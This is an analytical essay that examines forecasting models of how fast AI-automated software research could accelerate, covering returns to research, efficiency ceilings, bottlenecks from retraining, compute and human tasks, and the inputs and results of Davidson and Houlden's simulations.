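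The AI Futures Model, a more detailed forecasting model from December 2025, puts a limit on AI systems' "research taste", their skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. According to METR, superhuman taste speeds up research in the model's second phase, which continues past superintelligence to the physical limits of intelligence. The model's equation for software efficiency has a constant β and no ceiling.

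In the standard model, a limit on taste is closer to a fall in p than to a rise in β, so it slows progress without stopping it. The model's developers think the limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on how long it takes to reach superintelligence. They ignore the limits when calculating whether improvements in taste alone could make progress accelerate.

A distant ceiling matters less for Davidson's 2023 framework for Open Philanthropy, which estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. That period ends roughly where the standard model begins, so a limit that acted only in the last few doublings would hardly change the estimate.

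### A patchwork of smaller ceilings

All these models treat software as one quantity with one limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that the parts differ in how much they can still improve. They expect these differences to cause temporary growth spurts.

In their example of two necessary processes, the computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A satisfies

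1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

Suppose each process uses 50 units of computation and AI improves only the second. Doubling A2 lowers the total from 100 units to 75. A second doubling lowers it to 62.5, and a third to about 56.

The effect of A2 on overall efficiency, A, depends on the second process's share of the cost. If that share is 50%, a 1% improvement in A2 raises A by about 0.5%. As A2 improves, the share shrinks, and further improvements matter less. The share equals 1 − A/A1, so the growth rate of A is the growth rate of A2 multiplied by a logistic factor whose ceiling is A1. A single bottleneck is therefore one case where the logistic shape is clearly justified.

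Cunningham and colleagues' test for acceleration shows when the spurt ends. Here it needs an extra term for the change in the second process's share of the cost. If the second process follows the standard law of motion and w is its share, overall efficiency accelerates only if

(1 − β) + pw − (1 − w) > 1,

or w > (1 + β)/(1 + p). With a β of 0.25 and a p of 0.3, the process that AI improves has to account for more than 96% of the computation. With a β of 0.15, which corresponds to an r of 2, it has to account for more than 88%.

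If the second process starts with 99.9% of the cost, overall efficiency could in principle improve a thousandfold, or about ten doublings. With a β of 0.25, acceleration ends after a little over five doublings, when the second process's share of the remaining cost has dropped to 96%. Progress then slows unless AI also starts to improve the first process.

A low ceiling on one component does not always have such a drastic effect. For example, the kernels that run a model's calculations may have room for only one more doubling in efficiency. But if every calculation uses them, their efficiency multiplies the gains from better algorithms, so reaching their limit would end one source of progress and leave the others. A component's ceiling limits the whole system only when total compute is the sum of what separate processes use and the amount used by one of them stops falling.

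Many small multiplicative ceilings could together produce a gradual decline. Suppose that software efficiency is the product of many components, which all improve at the same rate until each reaches its own limit. The number of doublings available at the start varies evenly across components, from almost none to a great many. When half of the components can still improve, only a quarter of the total doublings remain, because those components are already at least halfway to their limits. In general, the share of components still improving is √(1 − s/N), where s is the number of doublings achieved so far and N is the total available.

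Using this share to slow the pace gives peaks of 1.5, 13 and 71 times the starting pace for the three values of r0. The peaks would be higher if researchers moved from exhausted components to those with more room for improvement. With few components, progress would slow in visible steps. It might also speed up again whenever AI became useful for a component that only people could improve before.

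AI may not help first with the components that have the most room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it could help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures, where testing an idea takes more. An early burst of progress might therefore end far below the efficiency ceiling, and anyone who fitted a curve to it could badly underestimate how much improvement remains.

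### Which shape does the evidence favour?

The best argument for a gradual decline is that some parts of software are much closer to their limits than others. *GATE* notes that a non-trivial fraction of standard algorithms already match the theoretical minimum for how their running time grows with problem size. This makes it unlikely that all sources of improvement will stay equally productive until software as a whole is almost at its ceiling, which is roughly what both a hard stop and a logistic brake on total efficiency require.

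There is also some evidence that gains depend on having more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. If some improvements only work at larger scales, a loop running on fixed hardware might run out of improvements early. This would favour a rule that slows progress from the start, perhaps more sharply than the linear decline.

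Other evidence suggests that returns could stay high for longer. Davidson and Houlden mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI in which r for language models is probably somewhat higher than the 1.4 estimated for image recognition. METR lists four things that AI companies have scaled up in turn: initial training, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for autonomous tasks, and computation at the time of use. One or two more could keep progress going, since new sources of improvement can replace exhausted ones and keep overall returns high for longer than any one source would. But comparing language models with image recognition does not show how r changes within either field, and the gains that METR lists came with large increases in computing power.

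Choosing between the shapes would require estimates of r for the same kind of research at several software levels, precise enough to detect small differences. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, the first 12 doublings lower r by 0.36 under the linear decline, by 0.11 under the late decline, and not at all under a hard stop. Twelve doublings would take three years at the pace Davidson and Houlden assume before automation.

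Current measurements are much less precise than that. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates of progress across all stages of training from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. They also cite figures suggesting that staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, the lowest and highest estimates of progress would imply returns to that effort of about 1.1 and 2.1. The gap between those returns is almost three times the decline that the linear rule predicts over 12 doublings.

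Better data would have to come mainly from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computation used to train recent models, their research spending over time, and the amount of computing power that AI systems use while doing research. They found no data on the last of these. Without such figures, the case for a gradual decline rests mostly on how software is built, and choosing between a linear decline, a late decline and a log brake is close to guesswork.

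## What besides the ceiling can slow or speed up the loop?

The standard model would leave out several other influences on the loop's pace even if researchers knew exactly how r declines. It assumes that better software benefits research immediately, that AI can do every research task, and that enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. These assumptions tend to make the modelled loop too fast, while holding hardware fixed makes it too slow.

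### Training new models

A better training algorithm improves AI researchers only once a company has used it to train a new model. Training the most capable models took about three months in 2025. Davidson and Houlden allow for this delay in their estimate of the initial speed-up. But if software progress then became much faster while training runs stayed the same length, training would take up a growing share of each cycle.

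In a variant of their model, the company avoids this by halving the length of its training runs each time the pace of software progress doubles. Doubling training efficiency normally lets the company train a more capable model in the same time. It can instead train an equally capable model in half the time, but then that doubling doesn't improve the AI researchers.

If the acceleration exponent, x, is 0.18, software has to double 1/0.18 = 5.6 times for the pace to double. Retraining adds one more doubling, making 6.6, so x falls to 1/6.6, or 0.15. When progress is slowing, the same reasoning works in reverse, because training runs can get longer again and the pace falls less with each doubling. Both cases fit one formula:

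x with retraining = x / (1 + |x|).

In the four-line algorithm, the line for the doubling time becomes

D(i+1) = D(i) × 2^(−x/(1+|x|)), with x = p(1 − 1/r(i)).

(The derivation in Davidson and Houlden's appendix mixes up some signs and has λ in place of p at the end. This is the corrected form.)

Retraining slows the loop only slightly unless acceleration is already strong. With constant returns, it multiplies the time to the blow-up by 1 + x, so an x of 0.18 delays the blow-up from 3.0 months to 3.5. With a ceiling 40 doublings away and a p of 0.3, the pace still peaks when r reaches 1. The peak hardly changes if r0 is 1.2, but it falls from 3.6 to 3.2 times the starting pace if r0 is 2, and from 21 to about 13 times if r0 is 3.6. Davidson and Houlden also found little difference when they reran their simulations with this correction.

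The correction does not work well near the ceiling. x/(1+|x|) stays above −1 however negative x becomes, so a doubling of software can never reduce the pace by more than half. With an r0 of 1.2, the last doubling before the ceiling would take less than 30 years, compared with about 70,000 years in the original algorithm. Longer training runs could hardly make up for a lack of new ideas, so the formula is best used only for the earlier part of the path.

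The formula also assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, compares this with a sudden start, using a simple simulation in which AI takes over research while training runs still last 100 days. The company spends half its training compute on finding better algorithms and half on continually retraining its AI. Software goes to infinity after about 16 months, compared with 5 months if better algorithms take effect immediately. If the first training run lasts only 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time instead of tripling it.

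The standard model, in which full automation immediately makes progress eight times as fast, resembles the sudden start more than the gradual one. With an r0 of 2, its pace peaks after 3.6 months, which leaves time for only one training run of the current length. This path is plausible only if companies have already shortened their training runs, or if most of the gains come from changes that do not require a new model, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Forethought also warns that shorter runs may require training on more chips at once. If this is hard, retraining could slow the loop much more.

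### A minimum time for each cycle

Training is one example of a delay in the feedback loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord analyses such delays in general, using the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. The standard model's equations have no generation time, so each improvement, however small, starts helping research immediately.

Ord instead treats progress as a series of separate steps, each with its own duration and its own gain in capability. Capability then reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

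- The durations of all the steps add up to a finite time.
- The gains from all the steps add up to infinity.

Capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if infinitely many steps fit before that date and their gains add up without limit. If the steps take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/4 month, 1/8 month and so on, infinitely many fit into two months, and adding a fixed amount of capability at each step is enough to reach infinity. If they take 1 month, 1/2 month, 1/3 month, 1/4 month and so on, they still become arbitrarily short, but their total duration grows without limit. Only finitely many steps then fit before any given date, so capability stays finite at every date even if each step multiplies it by an enormous and growing factor.

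A ceiling on software breaks the second condition, since the gains can add up to at most N doublings. The standard model therefore never reaches infinity, and the theorem doesn't change that. But a minimum generation time would still limit the speed of progress, and some paths in the standard model are extremely fast. At the peak of the path with an r0 of 3.6, for example, software doubles about every 13 hours.

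A long generation time does not strictly rule out such a short doubling time, because one trip around the loop could produce several doublings. But if a trip took a week, the AI researchers would have to find about 13 doublings, an 8,000-fold improvement, before any of the gains made them better at research. The standard model reaches this speed only because it assumes that each doubling immediately helps with the next.

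Capping the pace of doubling shows how much this matters. If software cannot double more than once a day, the path with an r0 of 3.6 takes only about five days longer to fall back to its starting pace. If software cannot double more than once a week, that path takes about nine months instead of three. The weekly limit does not affect the path with an r0 of 1.2, where doublings always take at least about ten days.

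In an appendix to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suggest that software progress could conceivably double effective compute every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. They argue that a company could implement and test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and that past improvements of this kind were worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. They present daily doubling as a theoretical limit and don't necessarily expect progress to get that fast.

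Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of S, so if software alone doubled effective compute every day, S would double about every 12 hours. That is almost exactly the peak pace with an r0 of 3.6, but the peak comes after 29 doublings, by which time the quick improvements may well have run out. According to the appendix, the time needed to train new models would then likely become the limit. Training currently takes months, though better software or chips could shorten it.

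Ord makes a similar point about short feedback loops in general. An AI agent can redesign the tools and prompts around it in seconds, but they are a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

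### When experiments become the bottleneck

Faster cycles do not help much if researchers have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. How much this slows the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily AI labour can replace experiments. The standard model sets σ to 1, so enough extra labour can raise research input to any level on the same hardware. If σ is below 1, labour and experiments are complements, and fixed computing power caps research input.

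This table shows research input, R, for different amounts of labour, with the hardware for experiments fixed and both inputs equally important at the start. All quantities start at 1.

| Labour | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

The first doubling of labour has nearly the same effect in both cases, so early data might not distinguish them. But if σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research input. With a parallel penalty, λ, of 0.6, extra labour can therefore raise the pace at most 1.5-fold.

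In the terms of the standard model, the labour elasticity, p, is no longer constant. If σ is 0.5, p equals 0.6/(1 + S), where S starts at 1, so p falls from the usual 0.3 to 0.2 after one doubling of software and 0.12 after two. Progress accelerates only while p is greater than β. Even without a software ceiling, acceleration ends after half a doubling if β is 0.25 (an r0 of 1.2), and after 1.6 doublings if β is 0.15 (an r0 of 2). In the standard model with a ceiling 40 doublings away, it ends after 7 and 20 doublings respectively.

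Software would keep improving after the acceleration ended, because a fall in p alone only slows progress. The initial speed-up, f, would also be smaller than in a model where labour can easily replace experiments, because f depends on that substitution too.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the conditions for explosive growth in software with fixed hardware and no ceiling. In the notation used here, they are:

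| Labour and experiments | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Complements (σ < 1) | β < 0 |
| Intermediate case (σ = 1) | β < p |
| Substitutes (σ > 1) | β < λ |

A negative β would mean ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since even a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion. If labour and experiments are substitutes, the condition for an explosion is easier to meet than in the standard model, because with enough labour, research can eventually progress without additional experiments. With a λ of 0.6, β could be as high as 0.6, instead of 0.3, and still meet the condition.

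It is unclear whether labour can replace computing power. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but someone eventually has to test whether an idea works at full scale, which takes computing power.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee if the two inputs are close substitutes, but the ratio should have changed little if they are strong complements. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which means the inputs are substitutes.

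A second version of their model gave the opposite result. It counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that an experiment of this size became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. The estimated σ was −0.10. It cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

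The second version is especially worrying if the loop runs on fixed hardware. Better algorithms make experiments more efficient, but they also raise the capability of the largest models in the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments stays the same. AI researchers could overcome this limit by becoming better than people at predicting full-scale results from small experiments, but Whitfill and Wu's model holds this ability fixed.

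The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio could bias the two estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. The second estimate is particularly vulnerable to this because it in effect assumes that the number of full-scale experiments never changed.

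Davidson and Houlden agree that having more hardware has not let companies run more experiments at the scale of their largest models. They see this as a reason for optimism about a loop on fixed hardware, because software has improved rapidly without growth in these experiments. They also think experiments matter less for improvements made after the main training run. However, much of the past progress may have come from the growing number of smaller experiments, which fixed hardware would also limit.

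To get more direct evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour (possibly AI agents) and computing power, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Tasks that only people can do

Human labour can become a bottleneck in the same way. The standard model starts at full automation, but AI might take over nearly all research tasks and still depend on people for a few. Tadepalli models research as many complementary tasks, so slow progress on some of them slows research overall.

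Suppose that people do 10% of the research work, AI does the rest instantly, and σ, now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. All the staff can work on the remaining 10%, so they do it ten times as fast. The research then takes 1% of the original time, so it goes 100 times as fast as with people alone. More AI labour cannot speed it up further. In general, if people have to do a share h of the tasks, research can go at most h^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast as it would with the same staff and no AI.

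Even a very small share of tasks left to people can limit the loop. At Davidson and Houlden's milestone for full automation, AI supplies 900 times as much labour as the human staff. If people still had to do 1% of the tasks and σ were 0.5, research could go at most 10,000 times as fast, and the human tasks would become the main bottleneck after three or four further doublings of AI labour. To avoid this for 20 doublings, the share of tasks done by people would have to fall below about 0.003%.

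But automating more tasks is not enough either. If a company employs 1,000 people and the AI labour on its chips is equivalent to 9,000 researchers, its total research capacity is at most that of 10,000 researchers, however many tasks AI can do. Automating more tasks then spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. The company needs more efficient AI to get past this limit.

Tadepalli therefore calculates two separate returns to research. The efficiency return is the number of times that the AI labour from a fixed stock of chips doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is the number of times that the limit set by human tasks doubles. Both have to be above 1 for acceleration to last, because only the weaker one matters in the long run. If the efficiency return is 1.1 and the capability return is 3, raising the second to 5 makes no difference to the long-run acceleration.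 (In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is more likely to be the weaker of the two.)

In this model, AI never does every task, yet progress can accelerate indefinitely if the human share shrinks fast enough. The standard model assumes full automation, so the human share is already zero and only the efficiency return remains.

People also contribute data, for example by writing expert solutions for AI to learn from. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that this source runs out once AI is better than the experts. AI would then have to create better data than any that exists, which would take extra work and slow the loop. But reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from the results of its own attempts, can already produce better data than people can, so Forethought does not expect the loop to stop. In the standard model, the extra work would appear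 as a higher β. If creating the data also used a lot of computing power, less would be left for running AI researchers and experiments.

### More hardware

More chips help with several of these bottlenecks because they can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Doubling all the hardware doubles both inputs to research, which in the standard model multiplies the pace by 2^λ, or about 1.5 with a λ of 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues cite a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year for the total stock of AI chips. If AI companies kept expanding their hardware at that rate, the pace would roughly double each year from hardware alone, not counting the benefit of training larger models.

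The effect is modest for a fast loop. With an r0 of 2, the pace peaks after 3.6 months, when the company would have about 40% more hardware and progress would be about 25% faster. Slower loops benefit more. With an r0 of 1.2, progress on fixed hardware takes 18 months to return to its pre-automation pace. By then the company would have six times as much hardware, enough to make progress almost three times as fast at any given software level.

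Growing hardware also lets progress keep accelerating for a while after r falls below 1. With an r0 of 1.2 and hardware growing 3.3-fold a year, the pace peaks at about 1.3 times its starting value, compared with 1.13 times on fixed hardware. The peak comes after about nine doublings, when r is 0.92.

Hardware can also grow while AI is still taking over research. In another variant, Davidson and Houlden phase in the initial speed-up over five years. AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first, and the effect rises steadily to its full value as hardware doubles 12 times. By the time AI does all the research, it has already found many of the easier improvements, so r is lower and the ceiling closer than at the start of the simulation. A sudden start in the standard model can therefore overstate the progress that follows full automation, unless r0 and N already account for this earlier progress.

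AI could eventually improve hardware as well as software. In their paper on three types of intelligence explosion, Davidson and colleagues distinguish two hardware loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. They roughly estimate each loop's delays and room for growth.

| Loop | Main delay | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
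| Software | Training new models: months | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Changing factories and printing new chips: many months | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | About 5 orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth |

Because of these delays, the hardware loops would probably have little effect on the first few months of a software loop, but they could matter a great deal after software progress slows. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, rapid software progress fades after about three orders of magnitude, and hardware loops later start slowly and become very fast. New kinds of chips could also make new software improvements possible, which would raise the software ceiling. But a large software gain might help AI shorten the delays in making chips, and the hardware loops could then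 begin before software progress had noticeably slowed.

### Money from better AI

AI can increase the supply of chips without designing or building them. Better AI can earn more money, which pays for more chips, and these make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues take a general condition for explosive growth from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues and apply it to AI research. They find that progress accelerates if the strengths of three kinds of feedback add up to more than 1.

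With the exponents of the standard model, and assuming that investment in hardware grows in proportion to income, their condition becomes

r + λy/β + yz > 1.

Here income rises y% when AI becomes 1% better, and AI improves z% when a company has 1% more training compute and data. The first term is the software loop. The second represents income spent on running more AI researchers and experiments, and the third, income spent on training larger models with more data.

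If r is 0.8, progress from software alone would slow down. If p is 0.3 and λ is 0.6, then β is 0.375 and the second term is 1.6y. Even if larger models bring no benefit (z = 0), progress accelerates in the long run if y is above 0.125, meaning that each 1% improvement in AI raises income by more than an eighth of a percent.

As software approaches the ceiling, β rises without limit, so the first two terms, r and λy/β, both fall to zero. Extra researchers and experiments help little when there is almost nothing left to discover. The third term, yz, does not depend on β, because a company can still train a larger model with its existing algorithms. Acceleration could therefore continue after software reaches its limit, but only if yz alone were above 1, which is a much harder condition to meet.

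The condition also doesn't show how soon the acceleration would start. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic loops to be slower than the software loop, and limits on electricity or capital could slow them further. They add that the economic loop can operate within a single company, without a noticeable effect on the wider economy. AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of their spending. So for now, the strength of this loop depends heavily on how investors respond to better AI, and there is little data on that.

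## What do the models give with published estimates?

Davidson and Houlden give each input a range of values. They then run the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The share of runs in which AI progress reaches a given speed is their estimate of its probability.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (f) | 2 | 8 | 32 |
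| Starting returns (r0) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Labour elasticity of the pace (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in orders of magnitude of training efficiency | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The first three inputs have log-uniform distributions, in which every doubling is equally likely, so f falls between 2 and 4 as often as between 16 and 32. The distance to the ceiling is equally likely to take any value in its range.

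### The initial speed-up

Most of the evidence on f is guesses by AI researchers. In one survey, five researchers considered the milestone that Davidson and Houlden use for full automation, in which there are 30 AI copies of each researcher, all thinking 30 times as fast. They expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to a tenfold speed-up in software, because they attribute only half of recent progress to software. When the same researchers estimated sources of speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up in software.

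Other estimates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. Its forecasters asked researchers how much more slowly they would work with a tenth of the computing power. The typical answer was 40%, which implies that full automation would make software progress about 21 times as fast. The forecasters also added up specific gains, such as better-chosen experiments and less wasted computation, and got a speed-up of 5 for AI that matches the best human programmers and 417 for AI that matches the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden's milestone lies between the two.

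The model's equation gives 15, but this is hardly independent evidence, because it uses the same assumed exponents as the rest of the model. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, lower than most of these figures, because they expect weaker AI systems to have made some of the easier improvements before full automation.

### The chain of adjustments to r

The estimate of r starts from better data, Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input. Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments to turn that figure into a value of r for fully automated research on fixed hardware.

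| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to work with (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns fall further before full automation (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

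The factor of 9/16 adjusts for growth in hardware. AI researchers have had much more computing power every year, and each new scale may have offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. A loop on fixed hardware would not have this advantage. The factor is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency takes to double, 9 months from Epoch AI and 16 months from OpenAI, which measured the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to hardware scale, although the two studies may differ for other reasons.

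The last adjustment already relies on the linear rule, so the median of 1.2 is partly a result of the assumed decline.

The factor of 2 for capability is a judgement about how many extra copies a better AI researcher is worth. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. With the other adjustments unchanged, these factors would give final values of about 1.0, which would mean no acceleration, and 1.5.

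Davidson later checked this factor in the online discussion of the paper. The median inputs imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research four times as fast. A separate calculation, based on the *AI 2027* survey and Greenblatt's estimate of the compute needed to improve an AI researcher, made it only 2.2 times as fast. Davidson concluded that he might have given too much weight to capability, though he doubted the lower figure too. With a p of 0.3, the 2.2 figure would reduce the factor from 2 to about 1.1 and the final r0 to about 0.7.

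Davidson and Houlden also estimate r without counting gains in capability. A fourfold gain in training efficiency lets the same chips run two to four times as many copies, so they lower Epoch AI's 1.4 to about 1. They put it between 1 and 2 after allowing for other ways to reduce the computing power that finished models need, such as storing their numbers less precisely. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software vary even more: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for programs that solve logic problems known as Boolean satisfiability problems, and 3.5 for a group of general problem solvers.

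To reflect this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden set the limits of r0 at a third and three times its median. Under this distribution, r0 exceeds 1 in about 58% of runs.

### The ceiling

Estimating the ceiling involved the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take about 10^28 calculations, compared with about 10^24 for everything a person learns in a lifetime, and they allow a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They then list ways AI learning could become more efficient than human learning, including more data (10 to 100,000 times), better data (3 to 300 times) and freedom from the brain's physical constraints (3 to 100 times). Multiplying all the gains on their list gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They reduce the upper figure to 10 because 14 seems extremely high and some gains may overlap. Adding the initial gap gives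 a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

### Simulation results

The table gives the probability that software alone produces at least three or ten years of AI progress within a year or within four months. A year of progress is the amount that software and hardware together produce in a year at the recent rate.

| Version of the model | 3 years within 1 year | 3 years within 4 months | 10 years within 1 year | 10 years within 4 months |
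|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| With retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Allowing for the time needed to train new models changes the results by only one or two percentage points. This may be due to chance, since two runs of the standard model also differed by about one point.

Gradual automation has a larger effect. The simulation that includes it gives faster progress than the standard one, even though gradual automation leaves fewer easy improvements for the time after full automation. Because this simulation starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r0 to 1.7 and move the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away, which more than offsets this loss. Davidson says that with the original inputs, the gradual version would give slower progress than the standard one.

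Davidson and Houlden trust the broad pattern more than the percentages. They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily average more than three times its recent pace, and might average more than ten times. They do not expect it to reach 30 times without a radically new approach to AI. By a rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

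A reader used the online version to show why ten years of progress in one year is much less likely than three years of progress in one year. Without a ceiling, the probability of ten years of progress is about 60%, roughly the chance that r0 exceeds 1. With a ceiling but an r0 of 3.6, it is also about 60%, the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years of progress away. Both conditions have to hold, and the probability is 33% if r stays constant until software reaches the ceiling. The linear decline in r lowers it to 18%.

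The probability of three years of progress in one year depends much less on the ceiling. The same reader found that letting r fall lowers that probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points. If r stays at 1, the outcome depends only on whether the initial speed-up is at least 6, which has a probability of about 60%.

### Do the units add up?

Davidson and Houlden count a year of software progress as four doublings of S and use the same rate to place the ceiling 24 to 64 doublings away. But if software accounts for only half of AI progress, a year of overall progress is worth two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Ten years of overall progress would then take 80 doublings. Since the ceiling is at most 64 doublings away, the probability of reaching ten years should be zero instead of 18%.

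Converting the orders of magnitude directly gives yet another distance. An order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings of training efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of S. A ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away would therefore be about 40 to 106 doublings of S away.

The paper's description is unclear about which conversion the simulation code uses, but the published results provide a clue, because different conversions imply different probabilities. The next table shows what the pace formula gives when integrated numerically over the ranges of all four inputs.

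| Doublings counted as a year of progress | Ceiling, in doublings | 3 years within 1 year | 10 years within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for the ceiling, 8 for the results | 24–64 | not calculated | 0% |
| 4 for both | 24–64 | about 73% | about 19% |
| 8 for both | 48–128 | about 57% | about 17% |
| Published results | – | 57% | 18% |

Only the version with eight doublings for both comes close to the two published figures. The ceiling in the simulation is therefore probably 48 to 128 doublings away, with a median of 88, although only the code could confirm this.

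The ceiling of 40 doublings in the earlier examples is therefore equivalent to five years of overall progress, which is closer than any ceiling in the simulation. With a more distant ceiling, the formulas still hold and r still reaches 1 after the same share of the distance, but high returns have much more room to speed up progress. With an r0 of 2 and a p of 0.3, the pace peaks at 3.6 times its starting value if the ceiling is 40 doublings away, and at about 17 times if it is 88 away.

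### Where the speed comes from

The choice of conversion matters much less at the median inputs. Full automation first makes progress eight times as fast. With an r0 of 1.2 and a p of 0.3, the formula for the peak then gives a further rise of 14% if the ceiling is 44 doublings away (the median under the stated conversion), and 31% if it is 88 away. The peak is therefore about 9 or 10 times the pace before automation, and nearly all of that comes from the initial jump.

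If progress stayed eight times as fast throughout the first year, software would double 32 times. That equals four years of overall progress at eight doublings a year. On the median path with a ceiling 88 doublings away, software doubles about 35 times in the first year, or 4.3 years' worth. The totals are close because the pace rises slightly and then falls, and the rise and fall nearly cancel over the year.

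Many of the runs that make at least three years of progress in one year do so because AI labour makes research much faster at the start and returns are high enough to keep it from slowing too soon. The 57% chance of reaching three years is therefore not the probability of a strongly accelerating loop. Most runs need substantial acceleration to reach ten years, since even an initial speed-up of 16, held constant for a year, would give only eight years of progress.

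### Objections to the inputs

The ceiling drew the sharpest criticism in the online discussion. One reader asked why better data should make learning at most 300 times more efficient, rather than three thousand or three million. The reader also worried that equations and a Monte Carlo simulation would make guesses look like evidence.

Davidson said he had asked people with relevant expertise to guess the size of various gains, then had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty was probably wider than his range, and added warnings to the paper. But he maintained that the estimates contained some information. For example, the interviewees might have named no large improvements beyond human learning, but they named several. He also argued that an explicit model lets critics substitute their own numbers.

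That defence is reasonable for the lower threshold. When Davidson raised the upper limit on the ceiling, the chance of three years of progress in one hardly changed, though a ceiling less than three years of progress away would make that impossible. The probability of ten years of progress in one is much less reliable, because it depends directly on how often the ceiling is more than ten years of progress away, and the evidence hardly constrains that.

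Another objection is that, since r equals p/β, the simulation should draw p and β separately and calculate r from them, instead of drawing r and p. High values of p would then tend to come with high values of r, making extreme accelerations more common. Davidson and Houlden reply that the best evidence is about r itself, from the ratio of software growth to growth in research input. If r is estimated at 2, a p of 0.6 requires a β of 0.3, while a p of 0.15 requires a β of 0.075. Learning that p is high should therefore raise one's estimate of β and leave the estimate of r unchanged.

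This argument is sound if researchers really have measured r, but it does not cover the initial speed-up, which also depends on how much labour matters. With λ held at 0.6 and α varying, the calculation that gives a speed-up of 15 at the median gives about 4 when p is 0.15 and about 230 when p is 0.6. The simulation draws f from its own range of 2 to 32, so it can combine labour that matters little with a very large initial speed-up.

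A more basic problem is that r may have fallen since the period the data cover. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is an average over 2012 to 2022. If returns fall as software improves, the estimate is too high for 2025, but Davidson and Houlden subtract only the decline expected after 2025.

The linear rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose the adjusted r of 1.7 applied in 2017, the middle of the period, and efficiency then rose by an order of magnitude every two years, or four by 2025. If the ceiling was ten orders of magnitude away in 2025, it was 14 away in 2017, so r would have fallen to 1.7 × 10/14 = 1.2 by 2025. Three more orders of magnitude of efficiency gains before the loop starts would bring r down to 0.85.

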